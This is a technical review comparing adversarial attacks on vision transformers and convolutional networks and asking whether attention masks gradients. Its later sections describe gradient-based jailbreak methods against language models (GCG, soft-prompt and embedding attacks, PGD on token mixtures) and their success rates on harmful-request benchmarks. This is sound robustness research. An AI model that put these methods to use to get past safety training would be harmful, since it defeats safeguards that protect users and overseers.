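In some language models, rounding sets attention weights to zero. Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) encodes the distance between two tokens by subtracting a penalty from their attention score. The penalty is the distance multiplied by a fixed slope, which differs from head to head. With a slope of 0.5, the penalty for a token 200 positions back is 100. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp et al., 2026) shows that such penalties eventually make the exponential too small for the number format to represent. The threshold is about 92 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider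 range than the standard one.

The penalty grows with distance regardless of the text, so underflow is certain once the context is long enough. Schröder and colleagues calculate that, ignoring query-key scores, 36.6% of the attention weights have underflowed at a distance of 2,048 tokens. Measurements in three published models closely followed the predicted curve. A head with a steep slope cannot attend to tokens beyond a certain distance, and no gradient can flow through its attention to them.

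To test whether this matters, Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters and asked them to retrieve a phrase from earlier in a long text. Standard ALiBi scored 0.08 out of 1 when the phrase was further back than the length of the training texts. Replacing the distance with its logarithm raised the score to 0.77, but results on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

A logarithmic penalty removes the underflow, but it also gives distant tokens far more weight, just as AAS changes saturation along with rounding. Capping the penalty near the underflow threshold comes closer to isolating the rounding error, because distant tokens keep a weight that is tiny but not zero. With the cap, the retrieval score stayed at 0.08.

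## The case that transformers are no harder to attack than other networks

Plain PGD breaks ordinary vision transformers almost completely, which it would not do if attention badly hid their gradients. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked four vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images that the model classified correctly, and allowed changes of up to 0.031 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. After PGD, the transformers still classified at most 1.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and none of the ImageNet images. After Auto-PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, they classified no images correctly on either dataset.

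The convolutional networks in the same test also fell to 0% accuracy under PGD. One of them, a large ResNet pre-trained on extra data, resisted the single-step FGSM attack best, keeping 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 56.3% for the best transformer. So the network whose first gradient was least useful to the attacker had no attention layers. PGD still succeeded against the largest transformers, using gradients passed back through all 24 of their attention layers.

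Mahmood and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with the approximate backward pass that Athalye and colleagues used against shattered gradients. This attack left the transformers with 13.4% to 28.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, much higher than PGD left them with. An attack that much weaker is unlikely to uncover anything PGD misses, so the check adds little to the PGD result.

### Early claims that transformers are more robust

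Two other studies from 2021 used much smaller changes and found an advantage for transformers. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) limited the attacker to changing each pixel by at most one grey level, or 1/255. Among models trained only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, transformers appeared more robust than ResNets of the same size, especially under PGD. Among models pre-trained on about ten times as many images, ResNets did better under FGSM and transformers under PGD.

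Their PGD took eight steps of one eighth of a grey level. A pixel could reach the limit only if all eight gradients had the same sign at that pixel, so the attack often could not change the image as much as allowed. The FGSM results don't suggest a hidden gradient either, because a single step did relatively more damage to transformers than to ResNets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attribute this to the layer that turns patches into tokens, which they think makes the first gradient correlated over larger areas of the image.

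*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* contrasts a small ViT's 55.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.001 with at most 30.0% for convolutional networks, but two convolutional networks in the paper's table exceeded that figure. A ResNet with a form of channel attention kept 35.4%, and ConvNeXt-S, which borrows design choices from transformers, kept 42.4%. The small ViT still led under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, at the same budget, with 48.1% compared with 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S and 13.2% for a ResNet-50.

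The paper also offers evidence that does not depend on gradients. In denoised randomised smoothing, one network removes the noise from many noisy copies of an image, and a second network classifies them. The share of copies assigned to the winning class determines a radius, and with high probability no change within that radius can alter the combined system's answer. With a required radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for the small ViT and 26.8% for a ResNet-50.

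Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures, but they apply to the system with the denoiser, not to the original classifier. The ViT also started with higher accuracy on the denoised images, 64.8% against 47.8% for the ResNet. As a share of that accuracy, the certified results are similar, at 61% for the ViT and 56% for the ResNet.

### Matching the models

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier comparisons of transformers and CNNs mixed the effects of architecture with those of model size and training. A typical one compared ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, to ResNet-50, with 25 million. The team instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, DeiT-S led by only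 4.3 points (22.1% to 17.8%), and at 4/255 both fell to zero.

Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially, using a one-step attack of size 4/255. The ResNet at first did much worse, and its activation function may have been part of the reason. Most ResNets use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and they cite earlier work that found this weakens adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent after they switched the ResNet to GELU, the smooth alternative that transformers use.

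| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Changing one function removed the difference, but the two models in the last rows were not trained in exactly the same way. The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT uses, and became unstable with DeiT's heavy data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD when Bai and colleagues trained it the way they trained the ResNet. The experiment therefore shows that two well-tuned models of similar size can be equally robust, but it does not show that architecture has no effect.

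### Patches and the patch grid

Transformers also seemed to resist adversarial patches better than convolutional networks until Bai and colleagues trained both with similar augmentation. Their attack covered up to a tenth of the image with four patches drawn from a set of textures. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT's training included CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of one training image with part of another and so trains the model on images that contain foreign patches. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix kept 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised this to 52.4%.

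Under a stronger patch attack, the transformer does worse than a ResNet. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained DeiT-small and a ResNet-50 with the same settings. They optimised every pixel of a 16 by 16 patch over 10,000 gradient steps. One patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images that both models had classified correctly, and the ResNet on 30.6%. Two patches fooled DeiT-small on 95.4% and the ResNet on 59.3%.

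Gu and colleagues aligned each patch exactly with DeiT's grid, so the attacker controlled every pixel of one token. If the patch were shifted by eight pixels in both directions, the attacker would control only a quarter of each of four tokens. The same shift would affect a ResNet much less, because a ResNet has no such grid. The factor of two is therefore a result for aligned patches and may be smaller for others.

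The gradient was clearly visible at these patches. A 16 by 16 patch covers 0.5% of the image, but after the attack the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside it in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on the ResNet. Gu and colleagues conclude that the patch misleads the model by drawing its attention. Ordinary damage does not have this effect. When they corrupted 96 of the 196 patches with noise, blur and similar distortions, DeiT-small erred on 7.4% of images and the ResNet on 18.2%.

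### Recipes for adversarial training

Transformers were at first hard to train adversarially, which Jain and Dutta later attributed to masked gradients in the training attack. Better recipes removed much of the difficulty without changing the attention layers. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* started from XCiT-S12, which had 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet when trained with the usual transformer recipe. Gradually increasing the size of the training attack over the first ten epochs added 0.66 percentage points. Dropping the heavy augmentation added 9.42, and a tenfold increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added 3.00. This brought accuracy to 41.78%, compared with 35.51% for the ResNet-50 with GELU.

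The light recipe also helped a convolutional network. ConvNeXt-T, about the same size as XCiT-S12, collapsed during adversarial training with heavy augmentation but reached 44.44% with the light recipe, more than XCiT-S12. The largest XCiT reached 47.60% and ranked first on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard at the time. The best convolutional network the paper listed from that leaderboard reached 38.14%, but it was smaller and was trained with an older recipe.

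*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* used a different training recipe: ordinary pre-training, stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, two kinds of augmentation that mix images, and gradient clipping. Without clipping, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, because the gradients exploded rather than vanished at the start of training. These were gradients with respect to the weights, so they don't show what gradients an attacker would get at the pixels.

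The results of the paper's comparison with convolutional networks differed for each dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation size of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50: 49.02 | Swin-Ti: 43.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-50-2: 51.33 | Swin-S: 44.88 |
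| Imagenette | ResNet50: 61.00 | Swin-Ti: 71.80 |
| Imagenette | WideResNet-50-2: 62.00 | Swin-S: 73.80 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2: 38.14 | Swin-B: 38.61 |

The transformers used the new recipe and the convolutional networks used a default one, so the table does not isolate the effect of architecture. The paper suggests that transformers are better suited to images larger than CIFAR-10's, which are only 32 pixels wide. Image size cannot be the whole explanation, because in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, an XCiT-S12 pre-trained adversarially on ImageNet reached 56.14% on CIFAR-10, slightly above a WideResNet's 54.92%. These rankings all date from 2022, so they don't establish which family leads now.

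### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Transformers and convolutional networks could have equal robust accuracy even if PGD works less well on one of them. If attention weakens PGD, switching to a stronger attack should lower a transformer's accuracy more than a convolutional network's. Bai and colleagues' figures for adversarially trained models show no such difference. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4.82 points more than PGD for DeiT-S, 4.76 for the ResNet with GELU and 5.85 for the ResNet with ReLU. Gaps of similar size to those in Jain and Dutta's transformers therefore also occur in networks without attention.

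Normally trained models vary much more. The next table shows results from *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* at 0.001, in per cent. ViT-SAM-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work when changed slightly.

| Model | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SAM-B | 63.4 | 59.8 | 3.6 |
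| ViT-B | 48.9 | 39.8 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-B | 46.6 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 2.4 | 36.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| ResNet18 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| VGG16 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 9.6 |

Swin-B looks more robust than a ResNet-50 under PGD and is much less robust under AutoAttack. PGD clearly overstates the robustness of some transformers, but attention alone can't be the reason. The first three models in the table share an architecture, and their gaps between PGD and AutoAttack range from 3.6 to 26.2 points depending on how they were trained. ViT-B's gap is also smaller than that of every convolutional network there.

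ConvNeXt-S is doubtful evidence that a network without attention can have a gap as large as DeiT-B's. The paper that reports this gap gives ConvNeXt-S 15.9% in another table, under what should be the same PGD attack, which would leave no gap. The effect of training also doesn't fully rule out attention as a cause. Lovisotto and colleagues measured much larger singular values in DeiT-B's attention matrices than in ViT-B's, so the training recipe that widens the gap may do so partly by sharpening attention.

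The attack used in adversarial training can also make PGD results misleading. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* first trained its largest XCiT on one-step examples. This model was more accurate than the medium-sized one under ten steps of PGD (52.22% against 51.50%) but less accurate under Auto-PGD (46.14% against 47.58%). Training the large model on two-step examples instead made it the more robust of the two under AutoAttack. Gomes's convolutional network had the same problem to a far greater degree after one-step training.

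### Pre-training, fine detail and patch size

Models differ in several ways that have nothing to do with a hidden gradient, and the effect of pre-training is the least settled of these. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more pre-training data made models more robust to their one-grey-level attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* found no benefit under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.001, where a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy and one without pre-training kept 13.2%. Pre-training clearly helps when adversarial training follows it. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, it raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average.

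Fine detail explains more of the difference between the two kinds of network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* split each PGD change into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies), then added only one part to the image. The transformer had an advantage only against the fine patterns. With an attack of size 0.01, the fine part left ViT-B with 33.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 3.3%, while the coarse part left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. The changes were split after PGD had finished, so neither part was the worst possible change of its kind.

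A more recent experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that low and middle frequencies account for much of an attack's effect on ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B. If fine detail has little effect on a model's output, the gradient for fine detail should be small, and following that gradient does not mislead an attacker.

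A hybrid model, which feeds ResNet features into the same twelve transformer blocks that ViT-B has, helps to separate this explanation from masking. Its accuracy under the fine part of the attack was only 7.3%. If the softmax layers in those blocks kept the fine pattern from working on ViT-B, they should have protected the hybrid too. The hybrid was more likely vulnerable because the ResNet at the front picks up fine detail and passes it on.

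Patch size matters less for small pixel changes. Two models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation differ in patch width, with 16 pixels in the first and 32 in the second. Their accuracy fell from 76.7% and 63.8% on clean images to 59.8% and 48.9% under AutoAttack at 0.001, so each lost a little under a quarter of its clean accuracy. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that 32-pixel patches did worse when the attacker rotated and shifted the image.

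### What a generous budget can hide

Near-zero accuracy at a large budget shows that PGD finds some adversarial example, but not that it finds the smallest. Suppose a change of 0.002 would fool a model on some image, but a poor gradient causes PGD to find only a change of 0.02. At Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet budget of 0.062, the attack still succeeds, so the result doesn't reveal the poor gradient. At a budget of 0.01, the attack fails and the model wrongly counts as robust on that image.

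The small-budget results in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* show how much this can matter. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Budget | ViT-S, PGD | ViT-S, AutoAttack | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.003 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

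PGD on ViT-S looks like a complete attack at 0.01, but at 0.003 it fails to find adversarial examples that exist for 18.6% of all images. The paper nevertheless argues that the ViT's robustness does not come from poor optimisation, because the loss under PGD levels off as the number of steps grows, at a lower value than for ResNet18. But the loss could also level off too low if the gradient stopped being useful to the attacker.

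At 0.003 the ResNet has almost no accuracy left to lose, so the 18.6 points don't fairly measure a problem specific to transformers. A fairer comparison uses budgets at which each model still classifies about a quarter of the images correctly under PGD. ViT-S at 0.003 then falls to 6.0% under AutoAttack, and ViT-L falls from 23.4% to 8.5%. At 0.001, two pre-trained ResNets fall from 24.7% to 8.1% and from 23.0% to 6.5%, while ResNet18 falls only from 24.9% to 14.3%. PGD therefore overestimates the accuracy of these transformers about as much as that of some convolutional networks, and more than that of others.

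The reply is stronger for patches. Gu and colleagues' attack, which ran for 10,000 steps with cross-entropy, failed to fool DeiT-tiny on 36.7% of images. Lovisotto and colleagues used 250 steps with momentum and a patch of the same size to reduce a model of the same design to 1.5% accuracy. The two groups trained or obtained their models separately and placed the patches differently, but the large difference suggests that the longer attack missed many adversarial patches. Transformers may therefore be even easier to fool with patches than Gu and colleagues' comparison implies. Since momentum follows the same gradients, the longer attack could have missed those patches because of how it searched, not because of attention.

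For adversarially trained models, the best evidence against masking comes from checks in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. Twenty PGD runs from random starting points reached very similar losses on both XCiT-S12 and a ResNet-50. Of 5,000 images, 2,345 withstood both versions of Auto-PGD. FAB then broke one more, and the gradient-free Square Attack broke none. (The counts imply 46.9% robust accuracy, not the 41.78% that the paper reports for XCiT-S12 elsewhere, so at least one of the figures must come from a different setting.)

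These checks have two weaknesses. XCiT's attention compares feature channels instead of patches, so a good result for XCiT may not carry over to an ordinary ViT. Also, three of AutoAttack's four parts follow the same gradients as PGD. If attention made those gradients unreliable, all three could fail on the same images, leaving a small gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Only Square Attack would be unaffected, and its random search can easily miss an adversarial example that a good gradient would find. The same objection applies to the equal gaps that Bai and colleagues measured.

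Theory gives some reason to expect little saturation in adversarially trained models. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output layer. In their data, one patch carries a signal that identifies the class and the others contain noise. Attention learns to favour the signal patch when the training attack is weak relative to the signal, but a moderately strong attack cancels the difference between signal and noise that attention would learn from. The attention weights then stay almost uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model.

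With uniform attention weights, softmax isn't saturated, so it doesn't mask gradients. This would fit Jain and Dutta's adversarially trained model, which lost little clean accuracy when they shrank its attention scores. But the theory assumes that training always finds the worst permitted change to the input. If masked gradients weakened the training attack, the attention weights could still sharpen.

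## The case that discrete text, not attention, defeats gradient attacks on language models

Gradient attacks work much less reliably on language models than on image classifiers, even when both are transformers. Many researchers attribute this to text being discrete, since an attacker has to replace whole tokens and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. On this view, attention has little to do with the failure, and gradient attacks should work well once the attacker can change the model's input continuously.

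Most of the experiments concern jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker usually adds tokens to the request to make a compliant answer more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the attacker tries to lower the loss, whereas someone attacking a classifier tries to raise it.

### Why the gradient misjudges a token swap

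A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Backpropagation gives the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. If a swap changes that embedding from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^\top H\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) + \dots$$

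The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the input changes. Attackers keep only the first term, the first-order estimate, because it takes little compute. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 20 positions to edit, a single backward pass yields a million estimates.

The higher-order terms that a gradient estimate leaves out are small if the new token's embedding is close to the old one. The second-order term grows with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large for a token twice as far away in the same direction. An image attacker can shorten the step until the estimate is accurate. With text, the shortest step is to the nearest other token, and a token that helps the attack may be much further away.

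Suppose that every embedding is a single number and the loss is $L(e) = (e-1)^2$. The current token sits at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 0.5, the estimated change is −1, close to the true change of −0.75. For a token at 3, the estimate is −6, but the loss rises from 1 to 4, so the estimate has the wrong sign for the token it ranks first. If the loss had a second valley around −3, a token there would help the attacker, but the estimate would be a rise of 6.

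On the same loss, PGD would move from 0 to 1 in small steps and reach zero loss. But no token has an embedding of 1, so a text attacker can do no better than the token at 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25.

Any part of the network, including attention, can contribute to the second derivatives. Swapping a token may change the attention scores enough to redirect a saturated head, which the gradient at the old token would not predict. The two explanations therefore overlap, because text forces the attacker to take large steps and attention may be one reason the gradient is wrong over them.

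### From HotFlip to GCG

Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018) introduced this way of estimating the effect of a swap in *HotFlip*, an attack on text classifiers. *HotFlip* represents each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the symbol's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the symbol's embedding, but unlike a lookup, the multiplication is differentiable. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate to find prompts that elicit factual knowledge from a language model.

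Guo and colleagues' (2021) gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) replaces each token with a random mixture of tokens and uses gradient descent to adjust the mixing weights smoothly.

The best-known attack on language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). It returns to single swaps but uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss. If the gradient estimate for a swap has the wrong sign, the attacker wastes only one run of the model.

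All this checking takes a lot of computation. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the original GCG at 256,000 model evaluations per attack, while PGD on an image typically needs between ten and a few hundred gradient steps. A successful GCG attack is therefore weak evidence that the gradient was good, because the attack may have succeeded mostly through checking.

### How well the gradient ranks tokens

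Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted swaps with the ranking by true loss. Over 640 samples, the concordance correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.044. Penalising tokens in proportion to their distance from the current one raised it to 0.285, which is consistent with distance causing much of the error. However, the shortlist contains only tokens that the gradient ranks highly, so a correlation near zero within it doesn't mean that the gradient is useless across the whole vocabulary.

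The penalty also improved the attack, reducing the average final loss on the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B from 0.347 to 0.268. A stronger penalty did less well, at 0.307, presumably because it excluded useful tokens that were far away. Evaluating more candidates can also make up for poor ranking. With eight times as many evaluations, the loss under ordinary GCG fell from 0.350 to 0.247. The attack with the penalty gained much less, going from 0.268 to 0.244.

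The results of a jailbreak experiment depend on both the quality of the gradient and the model's safety training. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) avoids the effects of safety training by studying feature visualisation in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Feature visualisation is the search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, and Gemma has not been trained to resist it. The paper takes its features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into more interpretable parts.

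One experiment replayed recorded GCG searches for 50 features and tried new swaps, half drawn from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and half from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. Within the gradient's shortlist, tokens near the bottom improved the activation almost as often as tokens near the top, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Many of the high-probability tokens also improved the activation despite a mediocre gradient rank. Some of these ranked at the very bottom, and they were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

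When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those the gradient ranked well, so the gradient did better than chance. They present these results as histograms without success rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

A comparison of whole attacks suggests that using gradients gives a modest advantage. GCG, which uses gradients, found a stronger activation than a gradient-free method on 56.4% of 486 features. The gradient-free method builds a text from tokens that the model considers likely and keeps the most promising versions. A combination of the two methods beat GCG on 70.4% of the features.

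GCG did better than the gradient-free method on features in early layers and slightly worse on features in the last ones. Distance between tokens can't alone explain this, since it is the same whichever layer the attacker targets. A feature in a late layer depends on the input through more attention and feed-forward layers, which could make the gradient less accurate over a given distance. Late features may also be harder to activate with a short text.

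Even with an accurate ranking, a search that accepts one swap at a time gets stuck when two swaps would help together but neither helps alone. Repeated GCG runs from the same starting text ended at activations with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation in a large text collection. Starting from more natural text led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

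### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

If token attacks use so little of the information in the gradient, a crude approximation should work almost as well. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, built one to save the compute that backpropagation requires. They recorded activations from an intermediate layer along with the exact gradients, then fitted a linear function that predicts the gradients from the activations. During an attack, they apply this function to the activations from the forward pass to get an approximate gradient.

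The experiments used predicted gradients in GCG, which still checked each candidate's true loss, and in FGSM (one step) and PGD (ten steps), which make small, bounded changes to the embeddings. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Attack | Gradient | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, one step | exact | 12.6 | 24.5 | 18.6 |
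| Embeddings, one step | predicted | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| Embeddings, ten steps | exact | 35.6 | 72.1 | 49.3 |
| Embeddings, ten steps | predicted | 3.9 | 18.7 | 15.4 |
| Token swaps | exact | 5.0 | 49.4 | 17.2 |
| Token swaps | predicted | 4.4 | 50.9 | 19.4 |

In the token attack, the prediction works as well as the exact gradient, within the margin of error. In the ten-step attack on embeddings, attacks using the exact gradient succeed three to nine times as often as those using the prediction. The exact gradient evidently contains much information that helps an attacker who can take small steps but makes no measurable difference to one who swaps tokens.

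The two kinds of attack used separate predictors, and Ciosek and colleagues report accuracy only for the embedding predictor. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, its predictions had the same sign as the exact gradient in 59% to 65% of coordinates, where guessing would give about 50%. The predictor for token swaps may be more accurate.

The experiment also lacks an important control, a version of GCG that proposes random swaps and then checks their true loss, so it can't show whether even the predicted gradient was necessary. The random baseline was a string of random tokens with no checking, which succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B.

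### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

In the same study, token attacks had little success against Qwen3-4B. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, GCG failed on all 100 requests with either kind of gradient, while the ten-step embedding attack succeeded on 30% of the 50 requests it was tested on. The GCG searches were much shorter than in the original work, so a longer search might have succeeded. Still, the model was not robust, and its gradient was good enough to guide a successful attack when the attacker could follow it in small steps.

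Attacks without limits on the size of the change succeed even more often. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (*Soft Prompt Threats*, 2024) added freely adjustable vectors to the input of four open models and moved them along the sign of the gradient. The attack succeeded on every request, except that it failed on 0.6% of requests to Vicuna when they added only one vector. They cite success rates for the text attack GCG of 56.0% on Llama 2 and 99.0% on Vicuna, so text and embedding attacks work almost equally well on Vicuna.

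The difference on Llama 2 is also smaller than it looks. Schwinn and colleagues used a generous standard, counting an attack as successful if any response during the optimisation lacked a refusal phrase. In one case, this raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested a new defence against both embedding and token attacks. On Gemma 2 9B without the defence, the embedding attack succeeded in 95.3% of cases. PEZ, a token attack that follows the gradient but rounds each vector to the nearest token before running the model, succeeded in 57.1%, with ten tries per request. The embedding attack could alter the request itself, whereas PEZ could only add tokens before or after it, so the two tasks were not quite the same.

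Easley and Farquhar got the 95.3% figure only after weakening the embedding attack. They set very small coordinates of the gradient to zero, because without this restriction the attack "essentially always" succeeded, whatever defence the model had. In the successful unrestricted attacks, the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals. Such small changes require the gradient to be accurate only near the original embedding, whereas the estimate for a token swap has to hold over a much greater distance.

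### What the contrast says about attention

Embedding attacks succeed on the same models where token attacks fail, although both send the gradient back through the same attention layers. If saturated softmax were the main reason token attacks fail, it should also stop embedding attacks, which rely on the gradient at every step and can't check a list of candidates instead. Their success is good evidence that saturation does not hide most of the useful gradient in language models.

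Schwinn and colleagues' result doesn't show that the gradient is strong, because they used only its sign, which doesn't depend on its size. Easley and Farquhar's work also suggests that an attacker can use a weak gradient. They needed to set some of the gradient's coordinates to zero, in effect an artificial underflow, and these coordinates had helped the attacker even though they were tiny. With this restriction, the undefended Gemma model remained easy to attack, but a model with their strongest defence resisted about half of the attacks.

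An embedding attack also has far more freedom than a token attack. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries about 16 bits of information, whereas an embedding in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 components, which at 16 bits each makes 57,344 bits. An attacker may therefore succeed by changing the values that attention passes on, without redirecting attention. The attack could then work even if the gradient through the attention weights were close to zero. The bounded attacks by Ciosek and colleagues reduce this concern but don't remove it, because even a small change can alter every component of every vector.

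One of their results looks more like gradient masking. A one-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B that followed the gradient's direction rather than its signs succeeded on 6.1% of HarmBench requests with the exact gradient and 12.6% with the predicted one. A predictor fitted to requests from the other benchmark reached 20.7%, although it matched the exact gradient less closely. Similarly, in an experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a substitute network gave better attacks than the target's own gradient.

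A simpler explanation, however, is that the predictor's training data gave every token's gradient the same length, which would spread the change over the whole request. The exact gradient puts most of the change on the tokens with the largest gradients. Ciosek and colleagues also chose the attack's settings to suit the predicted gradient.

Finally, saturation could hurt token attacks more than embedding attacks. A small embedding step rarely changes a score enough to redirect a saturated head, so the gradient correctly predicts almost no change in attention. A token swap might change the score enough to make that prediction wrong. One could test this by measuring the error of the first-order estimate twice, once normally and once with the attention weights fixed at their values before the swap. If the error nearly disappeared with the weights fixed, attention would be its main source. None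 of these studies makes this measurement.

### Weak attacks or robust models

When an attack on text fails, either the model is robust or the attack missed an input that would have worked. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, distinguished between these explanations by testing existing attacks on cases where brute force had already found an input that produced the unwanted output. Any failure on these cases was therefore due to the attack.

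The text attacks of the time, including GBDA, often failed this test. Carlini and colleagues concluded that when these attacks failed against a language model, this was no evidence that the model was robust. GCG appeared a month later and supported this conclusion by breaking models that earlier attacks had not broken.

The test shows that an attack is weak but not why, since an attack could miss the known solution because of discrete tokens, saturated attention or a poor search. Another experiment in the same paper gives more evidence about the cause. It used language models that also accept images, and changes to an image's pixels easily made them produce harmful text. The gradient still had to pass through the language model, but the attacker could follow it in small steps.

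### Relaxed gradients

Ordinary gradient descent can still work on discrete text if the attacker handles the rounding well. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, as GBDA does, and applied PGD to the weights. The attacker can then take small steps instead of relying on a first-order estimate over the long jump from one token to another.

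The difficulty comes when the attacker turns the mixture back into text. In the one-dimensional example, a mixture of two thirds of the current token, at 0, and one third of the token at 3 has an embedding of 1 and a loss of zero. Rounding to the token with the most weight returns the current token, with a loss of 1, and choosing the other token raises the loss to 4.

Geisler and colleagues limit this error with two projections. One makes the weights non-negative and sum to 1, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The other prevents the weight from spreading over too many tokens. In an example with a vocabulary of about 65,000, this left around ten possible tokens per position. After every step, the attack also rounds the mixture to text, computes the true loss, and keeps the best text so far.

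The table shows results on 100 requests to Vicuna after 60 seconds of computation per request.

| Attack | Success (%) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on mixtures | 87 | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83 | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40 | 29.3 |

PGD and GCG differ by four requests, which could be chance. GCG had also completed only about 18 steps by then, compared with about 1,700 for PGD, so the table compares speed, not what each attack can eventually achieve.

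PGD and GBDA both follow ordinary gradients through the same attention layers at about the same speed, yet PGD succeeds more than twice as often. Most of this gain came from how PGD represents mixtures of tokens, with smaller contributions from limiting how widely those mixtures spread and from letting the text change length. The way an attacker handles discrete tokens can therefore determine whether a gradient attack works, even when the model's attention is unchanged.

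Saturation may still affect the attack itself, because GBDA computes its mixing weights with a softmax, which can saturate just as the softmax in attention can. PGD avoids this problem by adjusting the weights directly. Geisler and colleagues don't test whether this explains PGD's gain over GBDA.

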